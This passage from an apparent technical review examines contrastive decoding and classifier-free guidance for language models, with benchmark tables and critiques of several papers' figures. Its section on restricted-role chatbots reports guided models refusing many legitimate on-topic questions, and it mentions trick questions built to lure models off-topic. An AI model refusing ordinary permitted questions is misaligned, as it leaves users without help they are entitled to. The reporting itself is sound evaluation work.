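| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% | 23.7% | 24.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 24.9% | 26.1% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 21.3% |

The best gain at pass@1, from 11.0% to 11.8%, amounts to little more than one task. With 100 attempts, guidance hurt at every strength at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, though not at 0.6. It hurt because it reduced variety. Many hard tasks that the unguided model occasionally solved had a success rate of zero under guidance.

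The results for the larger CodeGen models don't settle the matter, because the published conference paper gives identical figures for the 2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models at all three temperatures. At least one set must be wrong, and the paper gives no way to tell which. The preprint has the same error.

### Negative prompts and the chatbot study

The reference prediction can also come from a negative prompt instead of an empty one. Users of image generators were already writing negative prompts, such as "low resolution", to describe what a picture should not look like when Sanchez and colleagues brought the term to language models. Schick and colleagues had used introductions describing threatening or toxic text in a similar way in 2021. PREADD, by Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), which puts a toxic or biased passage before the prompt, is also earlier or concurrent work.

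In the chatbot study, the negative prompt was the default system prompt, an instruction to write "an appropriate response". The target prompt was an instruction to write something more specific, such as a sad response, a rap or a Python program. Sanchez and colleagues drew 1,740 random combinations of these instructions and user questions. For each combination, the chatbot GPT4All-J wrote one answer without guidance and one with γ set at random between 1 and 6. Volunteers saw both answers without knowing which was guided, and chose which better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's question.

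The study collected 611 votes from 71 people. At γ = 3, the best setting, 75% of votes favored the guided answer for following the system prompt. For answering the user's question, 52% favored it, and that share stayed roughly constant as γ changed. If the votes were spread evenly, each value of γ received only about 100, so the true share at γ = 3 could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 83%. The effect is still too large to attribute to chance. But 75% is the highest result from six settings, all tested on one weak chatbot from 2023, and the paper's abstract reports it without these details.

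The best strength was also much higher here than on the benchmarks, where it was usually below 2. Two system prompts that differ by a few words give similar predictions, so the difference between them probably needs a larger multiplier.

### Is guidance worth a model twice the size?

Running a model twice per token takes about as much computation as running a model with twice as many parameters once. Sanchez and colleagues compared these two uses of computation and concluded that a guided model generally does as well as an unguided one twice its size. They fitted curves of accuracy against computation for guided and unguided models. Guidance did significantly better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and significantly worse on WinoGrande and TriviaQA. They found no significant difference on the other five benchmarks.

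That is weak support for equality, because a comparison with only fifteen models per curve could easily miss a real difference, and it used each guided model's best guidance strength. The benchmark scores at γ = 1.5 allow a more direct check, and they show that guidance can only sometimes substitute for doubling a model's size. Guided Pythia-1.4B beats unguided Pythia-2.8B on three of the nine benchmarks. Guided LLaMA-7B beats the 13B model only on LAMBADA, while guided LLaMA-30B beats the 65B model on five benchmarks and ties on one.

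Guiding a model takes less memory than running one twice as large, as long as texts are not too long. A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads, and guidance roughly doubles this storage but adds no parameters. Suppose, in round numbers, that a model takes up 14 gigabytes plus 0.5 megabytes per token, and one twice as large takes up 28 gigabytes plus 0.8 megabytes per token. With guidance, the smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes plus 1 megabyte per token, which is less than the larger model up to about 70,000 tokens.

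### Leaving out a document or the earlier text

Some closely related methods remove only part of the input. In *Coherence boosting*, Malkin, Wang and Jojic (2021) found that language models make too little use of distant words. They subtracted a prediction based on only the most recent tokens, or on a question without its premise, which improved results on a range of tasks without further training. It also gave GPT-3 a record score on LAMBADA, two years before the guided LLaMA model's result.

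Context-aware decoding compares predictions made with and without a document, keeping the question about it in both. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for cases where a document contradicts what a model learned in training. Given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that it had won two. The outdated information affects both predictions, so subtracting the one made without the document reduces its influence. The method also made summaries more faithful to their sources. At α = 0.5, an automatic factual consistency score for LLaMA-30B's summaries of news articles rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

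Later tests were much less favourable. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used an existing set of documents altered to contradict what models had learned in training, and built a second set altered to agree with it. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first tested what each model had learned, then supplied true or false documents. All three papers used α = 1 for questions and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one.

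| Situation | Model and source | Accuracy without contrast | Accuracy with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered document contradicts memory, and the model should follow it | LLaMA-30B, Shi and colleagues | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| The same | Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues | 51.6% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary questions with a reliable document | LLaMA-30B, Shi and colleagues | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| Altered document agrees with memory | Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues | 88.2% | 64.0% |
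| Document right, memory wrong | Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues | 59.5% | 21.8% |
| Document and memory both right | Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues | 64.8% | 21.3% |
| Document wrong, memory right | Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues | 4.5% | 0.8% |

A document changes the probability of many words besides the answer, so the contrast can affect the output even when document and memory agree. In theory it should do nothing in that case, because the ratio would be close to 1, but Wang and colleagues found that it reordered the 20 most likely tokens just as much without a conflict as with one. When asked how many steps Toronto's CN Tower has, the model digressed into details from the document about who had climbed them.

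It is harder to explain the losses that Jiang and colleagues found when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, since the method was meant for this case. Much of the loss seems to come from the form of the answers. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then kept copying from the document. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B produced strings of underscores. Exact matching counts all of these as errors. A plausibility limit, which context-aware decoding lacks, might at least have prevented the underscores. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds such a limit to ordinary guidance and reports that it works well in practice.

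The method still hurts performance on ordinary questions when the contrast is milder. Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each of five datasets, and Llama 3 8B still scored lower on every one than it did with no contrast.

No positive α can help when the document is false. As an invented example, suppose that a model on its own gives odds of 20 to 1 for "Paris" over "Lyon" as the capital of France, and that a false document changes this to 3 to 1 for "Lyon". The document has multiplied the odds of "Lyon" by 60. Setting α = 1 multiplies them by 60 again, to 180 to 1. Recovering "Paris" requires mixing the two predictions with γ below about 0.73. Jiang and colleagues make the general point that values of γ between 0 and 1 compromise between memory and document, while values above 1 favour the document more than the model's ordinary prediction does.

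Both teams proposed a strength that changes from token to token. *AdaCAD* sets α to a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much the two predictions differ. On Llama 3 70B, this kept accuracy at 86.4% when document and memory agreed, but lost more than half of the gain when they conflicted, where accuracy was 62.8%. Jiang and colleagues also compare the model's confidence with and without the document, and move back towards memory if the model is more confident without it. Accuracy with false documents rose from 1–5% to 16–33%, depending on the model. Confidence is a poor guide to truth, though, and the models still answered most of these questions wrongly. The method also lowered accuracy in some tests, such as from 60.4% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on one standard set of questions with reliable documents.

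### Text diffusion models and adoption

Guidance is also used in text diffusion models, which start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds. According to *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025), developers commonly get the unconditional prediction by giving the model a fixed input, such as a fully masked sequence. This input stays the same even though the model's confidence differs between positions and changes from round to round. The paper instead proposes masking the positions where the model is least confident.

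*Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a model that predicts continuous vectors and refines them before turning them into words. The model learns an unconditional prediction during training, as image models do, by masking the earlier text. Guidance worked best at γ between 1.5 and 3, and higher values again made the output more coherent but less varied.

Adoption in ordinary language models seems to have been limited. By 2024, Sanchez and colleagues reported that Hugging Face and llama.cpp, two leading open-source projects for running models, had added their method. Researchers were still extending and testing it in 2026, mostly on open-weight models. None of the work described here reports its use in a commercial chatbot, although classifier-free guidance became a standard part of leading image-generation products.

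One likely reason is the extra computation, and another is that many commercial interfaces do not provide logits. Instruction tuning also removed much of the demand. Sanchez and colleagues observe that interest in controlling text through token probabilities largely faded once users could ask a model for "very happy text".

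## Contrasting two instructions or personas in the same model

The chatbot study by Sanchez and colleagues used a default system prompt as the reference. In January 2026, Dong and colleagues turned that comparison into a general control they call system prompt strength. The target condition is the desired persona, and the reference is a default prompt such as "You are a helpful and harmless assistant". They argue that training favours helpful, articulate and well-informed answers so strongly that a prompt asking for anything else often fails to change the answer, as in the iron example.

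The experiments used five open-weight chat models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 32B. All of them used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Every test included α = 0, which uses the persona prompt alone, so the results can be compared with plain prompting.

### Instructions, students and writers of different ages

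One test, IFEval, uses constraints that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words without a comma. Dong and colleagues put the constraints in the system prompt and the request in the user's message. Rearranging the prompts this way changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so it can't explain the gains. In another test, they used the system prompt to tell the model to solve maths problems as a strong or a weak student. The table gives percentages at α = 0, 1 and 2.

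| Model | Instructions followed (strict) | Correct as strong student | Correct as weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 | 88.0 → 46.5 → 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 | 94.5 → 44.5 → 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 | 43.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 |
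| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 | 19.0 → 13.0 → 10.5 |

At α = 1, every model followed instructions better, but more than half of the total gain came from Llama. According to the paper's text, the average gain was 5.2 points, but in its table the average is 3.1, or 1.7 without Llama. The models with the lowest starting accuracy also gained most, according to the text, but the two lowest actually gained least. At α = 2, every model except Llama did worse than without contrast.

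The gain from contrast depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Dong and colleagues tried five versions of the IFEval system prompt on Qwen2.5 7B, and the gain at α = 1 ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points (the paper's text gives a range of 5.4 to 7.2). The version that scored highest without contrast (63.8%) gained least and scored lowest with it (65.0%), while the version that scored lowest without contrast (56.8%) scored highest with it (68.6%). The choice of wording therefore affected the final score less when contrast was used. The main results for this model use the version that gained least, so they may understate what the method can do.

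The effect on the weak student was much larger. Qwen2.5 14B solved 91% of the problems when the prompt alone told it to be weak at maths, almost as many as when told to be strong. At α = 2 it solved 11%. But the strong student's score also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's errors probably come from general damage to the model's reasoning rather than from better acting. Accuracy scores don't distinguish believable student mistakes from garbled calculations. At α = 1, the gap between the two students was already 58.5 points, and the strong student's score had fallen by only 2.5 points. Prompting alone was also more effective than the paper suggests, since it lowered Olmo's accuracy to 19%.

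A third test puts statements of a persona's views into the system prompt and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's answers about politics, ethics, personality and risk can move. With one statement, α = 2 raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 0.60 to 0.73, the largest gain of any model tested. However, a detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 0.77 and 0.82 for the same model and settings, a gain of only 0.05.

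Dong and colleagues write that contrast lets one statement do what would otherwise take several examples. But in all five models, five statements without contrast scored higher than one statement with contrast at α = 2. For Qwen2.5 7B, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73, and adding contrast to the five statements raised their score slightly, to 0.91. A fuller description of the persona is probably worth trying first, since it doesn't require a second pass through the model.

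Dong and colleagues also had the models write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. They used a readability formula to estimate the school grade of each text, then compared that grade with a target for the persona. Qwen2.5 14B's average error fell from 3.4 grades to 1.8 at α = 2, while the other models' errors fell by 10% to 25%.

Most of the remaining error came from the youngest persona. Without contrast, Qwen2.5 14B wrote at grades 7.7 and 8.2 under two prompts for a 6-year-old, and at grades 8.6 and 12.9 under two prompts for a 12-year-old. At α = 2, all four fell to between 6.3 and 6.9. That is about right for a 12-year-old but well above the grade 2 target for a 6-year-old, and the two personas now sounded much alike. Under one prompt for an 18-year-old, contrast lowered the grade too far, from 14.4 to 9.1, when the target was 12. The formula has no term for a target level, and the right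 distance from the default differs between personas.

### A default or a negative reference prompt

The reference prompt determines which parts of a persona the contrast exaggerates. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who states, "I am of low STEM proficiency". Compared with no statement, this makes scientific words in general more likely, because it brings up the subject. If the reference is instead a statement of high proficiency, both prompts bring up the subject, so mostly the difference in proficiency remains.

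Dong and colleagues tested this choice on chatbots with a restricted role, such as a medical assistant that should refuse questions about anything else. The target prompt described the role, and the reference was either the default prompt or a negative prompt describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question. The questions covered 21 fields, and some of the off-topic ones were designed to trick the model into answering. Each cell below gives the percentage for the role prompt alone, the default reference and the negative reference, in that order. Both contrasts use α = 2.

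| Model | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses ordinary off-topic questions | Refuses trick off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 / 25 / 76 | 66 / 86 / 54 | 35 / 62 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89 / 75 / 93 | 33 / 59 / 46 | 45 / 67 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90 / 73 / 94 | 52 / 79 / 65 | 18 / 43 / 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 / 44 / 97 | 18 / 81 / 55 | 1 / 30 / 4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80 / 61 / 94 | 50 / 77 / 54 | 14 / 30 / 13 |

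With the default reference, every model refused more questions of all kinds, including ones it should have answered. Llama's acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. The paper's table shows acceptance falling in all five models, although its text says that acceptance stays stable or even increases.

The formula suggests why this happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient asks a legitimate medical question, and that the probability of a refusal is 0.02 under the role prompt and 0.001 under the default prompt. The ratio is 20, and α = 2 squares it, so the refusal's weight becomes 0.02 × 20² = 8. The weight of answering is about 0.94. The model will therefore probably refuse, although it was 98% likely to answer under the role prompt alone.

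The negative reference avoided this problem. On-topic acceptance stayed nearly level for Llama and rose in the other four models. The models must therefore have been about as likely to refuse legitimate questions under the negative prompt as under the role prompt, perhaps because the negative prompt also mentions a role. For Llama, the negative reference was clearly better on ordinary questions. With the negative reference at α = 3, Llama refused 62.8% of ordinary off-topic questions and still answered 96.2% of on-topic ones. With the default reference at α = 1, it refused about as many off-topic questions (60.6%) but answered only 72.5% of on-topic ones. The 45-point gain in refusals reported in the abstract seems to come from the negative reference at α = 3.

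Trick questions gave the opposite result. The default reference increased refusals in all five models, while the negative reference barely helped Llama and made the other four slightly or clearly worse. Yet the paper's text describes the negative prompt's advantage as particularly evident on these questions. A well-disguised question may not look off-topic under either prompt, leaving little difference to amplify. That would explain why the negative reference didn't help much, but not why it made four models worse.

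The better reference therefore depends on which error matters more. A default reference suits a system where answering a forbidden question is much worse than refusing a legitimate one, but if most users ask in good faith, a negative reference is the better choice.

### How much the contrast adds to a good prompt

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, pair every positive prompt with a negative one. To make a model rely on a document, for example, the positive prompt tells it to answer from the document and the negative prompt tells it to answer from its own knowledge. A plausibility limit removes unlikely tokens, and each remaining token gets the score

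log p − γ log q

This γ differs from the γ of guidance papers. Taking out a factor of 1 − γ gives the common formula:

(1 − γ) × [log p + α (log p − log q)], where α = γ / (1 − γ)

The factor in front acts as a temperature of 1/(1 − γ). Bi and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for text. This gives the same token ranking as α = 1 but doubles the temperature.

They motivate the method with cases in which a prompt almost succeeds. In one, they told Llama 2 7B that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's home country. This raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still answered "French". The gap had shrunk by 6.5, to 0.5. With the prediction made without the false statement as the reference, any α above 0.08 would make "English" the answer.

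Bi and colleagues compared PromptCD with two plain prompts from earlier work, using three sets of questions with documents that contradict what the models learned in training. One of the prompts presents the document as somebody's opinion. On the Natural Questions set, Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer 43% of the time without special instructions, 75% with the opinion prompt and 76% with PromptCD, so the opinion prompt alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

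Across four models and three question sets, PromptCD beat the better of the two prompts in ten of twelve comparisons, typically by about two percentage points. The largest gain was with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, where PromptCD scored 86% and the better prompt scored 73%. Both losses were on Llama 3 8B. PromptCD was also often better at suppressing the remembered answer, which appeared in 21% of Llama 3 8B's responses on Natural Questions with the opinion prompt and in 7% with PromptCD.

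Bi and colleagues did not report results for the positive prompt alone in the paper's other tests on text. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 32.0% to 49.2%, compared with 39.2% for DoLa. The models also resisted more attempts to obtain harmful answers. Some or most of these gains may come simply from asking for honesty or safety.

PromptCD depended heavily on its plausibility limit. To check for nonsense, Bi and colleagues measured the share of responses that contained either the document's answer or the remembered one. Removing the limit cut this share from 78% to 31% for Llama 2 7B, and by 27 to 42 percentage points for the other three models. The strength mattered less, with Llama 2 7B giving the document's answer 77% of the time at γ = 0.2, 79% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8 (α = 0.25, 1 and 4), averaged over the three question sets. Generation took 1.65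 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

### Adapting answers to one user

*Context Steering* applies the common formula to facts about the user. The target condition contains a statement such as "I am a toddler" before the question, and the reference condition contains only the question. The paper's strength parameter, λ, equals α. At α = −1, the formula returns the answer without the statement, and values between −1 and 0 weaken the personalisation. In the toddler example, Llama 2 7B explained Newton's second law using F = ma and cars of different masses at α = −1, and using a toy car being pushed at α = 0. At α = 3, its answer included giggles, capital letters and a game of chase.

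He and colleagues had 15 people each rate how well 70 film descriptions fitted a stated taste. They deliberately mismatched the films and tastes, for example by pairing *Blade Runner 2049* with someone who likes comedies. Ratings rose as α increased from −1 to 3 (rank correlation 0.67), so people noticed more personalisation than a plain statement of taste produced.

However, the raters judged how personalised the description was, not whether it was accurate or useful. At α = 0, the model warned the comedy fan that the film might not suit them. At the highest strength, it described the villain's delivery as campy comic relief, which few viewers would agree with. Accuracy on a set of elementary science questions fell by at most 4.6% at α = 3, but such questions don't test whether the model distorts a description to match the reader's tastes.

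A second comparison used GPT-4 as the judge, after its choices between pairs of answers had matched people's up to 68% of the time, or 77% with ties broken. Repeatedly asking the model to make its answer more personal also reliably increased personalisation, while giving the model a worked example sometimes reduced it. The main advantage of the contrast over repeated requests was that it used less computation, because each new request makes the conversation longer.

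The same arithmetic can estimate which statement best explains an existing text. He et al. took tweets that express hatred indirectly and computed how probable each tweet was under several candidate statements, such as "immigrants are taking over". Choosing the most probable statement identified the implied message in 82% of tweets about Black people, 47% of those about immigrants and 60.5% of those about Muslims. Asking a language model directly was less accurate for the first two groups (50% and 37%) and slightly more accurate for the third (62%). Humans were more accurate than both methods for all three groups.

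Users can't always say what they like, so *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers it from 50 to 100 pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. It starts with about 40 attributes, each with its own system prompt, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". For each attribute, a small model computes the log-ratio of each reply's probability under that prompt to its probability under a plain assistant prompt. The attribute's weight is proportional to the average log-ratio of the preferred replies minus that of the rejected ones, so it can be positive or negative, and finding it requires no training.

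To write a new reply, Drift adds the weighted differences to the prediction of a larger model:

new logits = large model's logits + 2 × the sum over attributes of weight × (small model's logits with the attribute − small model's logits with the plain prompt)

This is the variant with a third, neutral prediction, as in DExperts. Kim and colleagues kept the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, so each token needs one pass through the large model and eight through the small one. Using this method, they found that a user who practised languages with chatbots strongly preferred concise replies and disliked proverbs and old-fashioned English.

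On invented personas, Drift predicted preferences from 50 examples better than a conventionally trained reward model did from 500. A reward model and a GPT model then judged replies according to the same personas' preferences. They chose Drift's replies over the large model's unsteered ones in 61% to 63% of comparisons, while the best rival method reached 56%. Kim and colleagues also looked at replies for real users, but could not ask those users to rate them.

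Kim and colleagues do not compare Drift with a plain prompt, although the test would be easy to run. Once Drift has identified the seven attributes, a developer could list them in the large model's system prompt. Kim and colleagues object that people describe their own preferences badly, and they found that GPT-4 could predict real users' choices from their self-descriptions only 57% of the time, but this prompt would use the attributes Drift identified instead of self-descriptions. Without that test, the results support Drift's method of finding preferences more than its use of contrast to act on them.

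Drift also made the large model less certain, raising the average entropy of its next-token predictions from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. In Sanchez and colleagues' tests, guidance based on the difference between predictions with and without a prompt made the model more certain. Drift may differ because its adjustments come from another model and often favour words that the large model had not ranked highly.

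### Combining several contrasts

Drift adds log-ratios, which amounts to multiplying the underlying probability ratios. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, instead add the ratios themselves. Their method, multi-objective contrastive alignment, gives each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, an expert prompt that encourages it and an adversarial prompt that discourages it. With p₁ and q₁ as a token's probabilities under the two prompts for the first goal, and w₁ as the user's weight for that goal, the new probability is proportional to

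w₁ × (p₁ / q₁) + w₂ × (p₂ / q₂) + …

The two rules treat conflicts between goals differently. Suppose one token has a ratio of 10 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, while another has a ratio of 2 for both. With equal weights, addition gives the first token 5.05 and the second 2. Multiplying the square roots of the ratios gives them 1 and 2, so the second token ranks higher. Addition can therefore favor a token that strongly serves one goal but works against the other, which seems undesirable when one of the goals is safety.

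The formula also has no separate factor for how likely a token is, so a plausibility limit of 0.1 is needed to exclude nonsensical tokens, as in Li and colleagues' original method.

To find the prompts, the model first writes several replies to a question, and a separate reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scores them. The best and worst replies then serve as examples for writing even better and worse ones. After a few rounds, a model such as GPT-4 reads the best and worst replies and writes an instruction that would produce each kind.

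The gains were clearest on models without further training. On one set of conversations, the helpfulness score of the basic Llama 2 7B rose from 0.47 to 1.03. Versions already tuned for each goal with reinforcement learning improved only from 2.68 to 2.86 on helpfulness and from 2.77 to 2.80 on harmlessness. On a second dataset, the tuned model's helpfulness score fell from 2.18 to 2.05.

Fu and colleagues also tested two simpler alternatives on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. One was a plain prompt that asked for the desired quality by name, and the other mixed the predictions under the expert prompts without subtracting anything. Both gave a worse range of trade-offs between the goals. The second comparison is more informative because it keeps the optimised prompts and removes only the contrast. But the researchers used reward models both to choose the prompts and to score the results,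 and the reward models in these tests predicted human preferences correctly only 73% to 78% of the time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* that different parts of a character matter at different moments. A character's skills and temperament should shape her reply when she jokes about martial arts, while her views on education should shape it when she advises a friend about a child. Their method, Persona Dynamic Decoding, uses the full character profile as the target condition. For each attribute, the reference is the profile with that attribute removed.

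The model first drafts a reply with the full profile. The importance of attribute i is

Iᵢ = log P(draft | full profile) − log P(draft | profile without i)

An attribute that makes the draft much more probable gets a high importance. The method then generates the reply again, using only the two most important attributes. For every candidate token, it computes rᵢ, the token's log-ratio for attribute i plus that of the token before it. The adjustment is

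new logits = full-profile logits + (I₁r₁ + I₂r₂) / √(r₁² + r₂²)

The numerator resembles the common formula, with a different strength for each attribute. The division bounds the adjustment and favours tokens whose log-ratios match the order of importance. As written, it also discards the size of the log-ratios, so a token with r₁ = r₂ = 0.01 gets the same bonus as one with r₁ = r₂ = 3, even though the profile hardly affects the first. Still, removing the division lowered the average role-play score from 2.85 to 2.80 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.81 to 2.71 on Llama 3 8B.

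Liu and colleagues compared the method directly with a prompt containing the full character profile. These are the results for 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, and for a benchmark of the Big Five personality traits:

| Measure | Model | Profile prompt | Persona Dynamic Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, average score | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.83 | 2.85 |
| Role-play, average score | Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 2.81 |
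| Speech that fits the character | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Speech that fits the character | Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 2.96 |
| Personality traits, 1 to 5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.53 | 4.57 |
| Personality traits, 1 to 5 | Llama 3 8B | 4.47 | 4.57 |

The margins are small for Qwen and larger for Llama. When GPT-4o compared role-play replies directly, it chose the new method's reply over the profile prompt's in 49% of cases for Qwen and the prompt's in 39%, with the rest tied. For Llama, the figures were 39% and 31%. The new method requires the model to write a draft, score it once without each attribute, and then make three predictions for every token of the final reply.

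## What the adjusted sampling aims at and what it misses

Every method described so far adjusts next-token probabilities, but the aim is to change whole texts. Applying the common formula to whole texts gives the tilted distribution, which is the best compromise between a high log-ratio and staying close to the original model. Steering one token at a time only approximates this distribution, because it doesn't account for how each token affects the text that follows.

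### The log-ratio as a reward

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The log-ratio of a whole text x is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

R(x) = log P(x | target) − log P(x | reference)

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, treat R as a reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase. They compute it by adding one of two fixed sentences to a question, one introducing a response with "excellent reasoning" and the other a response with "wrong reasoning". The method doesn't check whether the answer is right, so the quality of the reward depends on what the model associates with those two phrases.

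Maximising R alone would select whichever text has the highest ratio, however improbable it is. Reinforcement learning usually prevents this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. The divergence is the average, over texts drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and 0.37 when a fair coin becomes one that lands heads 90% of the time.

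The compromise is to choose the distribution that maximises

α × (average R) − (KL divergence from the target distribution)

The solution is the tilted distribution:

new P(x) ∝ P(x | target) × e^(αR(x)) = P(x | target) × (P(x | target) / P(x | reference))^α

The quantity to maximise equals a constant minus the KL divergence of the new distribution from the tilted one. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the only one that reaches the maximum.

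*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula from distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. It shows that ordinary imitation is equivalent to maximising a reward, the log-ratio between the teacher and any reference model, minus an equally weighted KL penalty for moving away from that reference. If the reward counts λ times as much as the penalty, the ideal student is the tilted distribution with λ = 1 + α. The extra 1 appears because the penalty is for moving away from the reference instead of the target.

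Tan and colleagues measure it from a third distribution, the model's ordinary prediction with neither sentence added. The solution is then the ordinary probability of the text multiplied by e^(αR), which is the whole-text version of the variant with a neutral prediction.

### The future correction

To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, the common formula needs one more factor:

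new probability of token v ∝ (original probability of v) × (ratio of v)^α × F(v)

F(v), the future correction, is an average over every way the original model might continue after v, with each continuation weighted by its probability. The value averaged is the product of the ratios of all the later tokens, raised to the power α. Tan and colleagues prove this formula for their contrast and note that it is a case of a known result in reinforcement learning. Ordinary steering sets F to 1 everywhere, which is correct only for the last token.

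Take an invented text of two tokens, with α = 1 and a neutral prediction as the starting point. The first token is A or B, equally likely, and both have a log-ratio of zero. After A, every continuation has a ratio of 1. After B, there are two equally likely continuations, with ratios of 4 and 0.25. (These ratios arise if the target condition gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference condition gives them 0.2 and 0.8.)

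| Text | Neutral prediction | Token-by-token steering | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then anything | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| B, then the continuation with ratio 4 | 25% | 47% | 64% |
| B, then the continuation with ratio 0.25 | 25% | 3% | 4% |

Token-by-token steering gives A and B equal probability as the first token. The future correction is 1 for A and 2.125 for B, the average of 4 and 0.25. The tilted distribution therefore picks B with probability 2.125 / 3.125, or 68%. After B, both methods choose between its continuations in the same proportions, so the whole error comes from the first choice. The error grows with a stronger contrast. At α = 2, the tilted distribution picks B 89% of the time, while token-by-token steering still picks it half the time.

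Sanchez and colleagues also use this token-by-token shortcut when they apply guidance. The shortcut is hard to avoid because an exact calculation has to cover every possible continuation. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same obstacle for text diffusion, where the normalizing sum may need N^L terms for a vocabulary of N tokens and a text of length L. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of length 100, that is about 10^470 terms.

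### Contrastive beam search

Tan and colleagues try to recover some of the missing foresight by judging longer pieces of text. Their contrastive beam search keeps 16 unfinished answers and extends each by 32 tokens, sampled from the ordinary model. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token plus α times its average log-ratio, then keeps the best four and makes four copies of each. Finished answers go into a pool, and the search returns the one with the highest score. (The paper writes 1/α for what is α here.)

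The paper includes a bound on the error from ignoring everything beyond the current 32-token piece. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which lies between 0 and 1. For a single decision the distance is at most

tanh(α × r × n)

where r is the largest log-ratio that any token can have, in either direction, and n is the number of tokens still to come after the piece. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the bound shrinks as the answer nears its end. Over a whole answer, scoring in pieces of 32 tokens lowers the bound about 32-fold compared with token-by-token steering.

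However, the bound guarantees almost nothing at realistic lengths. With α = 0.25 and r = 1, the bound is 0.99 when ten tokens remain. For an answer of 3,072 tokens, the maximum in the experiments, the bound on the total error is about 36,000, even though the distance can't exceed 1. The search also keeps the highest-scoring answers instead of drawing them in proportion to their tilted probability, and the averaging changes how length affects the score. The method is better understood as a search for high-reward answers than as a way of sampling from the tilted distribution.

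The experiments mainly compared contrastive beam search with power sampling, which uses no contrast. Power sampling's target distribution raises the model's probability for each whole answer to a power, here 4, so it favours answers that are already likely under the model. The table gives accuracy in percent for power sampling at a temperature of 0.25 (usually its better setting), then for contrastive beam search at α = 0.25 and α = 0.7. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

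| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.0 / 48.0 / 43.6 | 28.7 / 23.8 / 32.9 | 13.1 / 10.6 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 64.6 / 67.2 / 69.4 | 56.1 / 60.4 / 58.5 | 24.1 / 24.7 / 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.6 / 61.0 / 64.0 | 73.8 / 74.4 / 73.2 | 28.3 / 31.3 / 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 43.0 / 46.2 / 45.8 | 53.7 / 51.2 / 51.8 | 27.8 / 36.9 / 25.8 |

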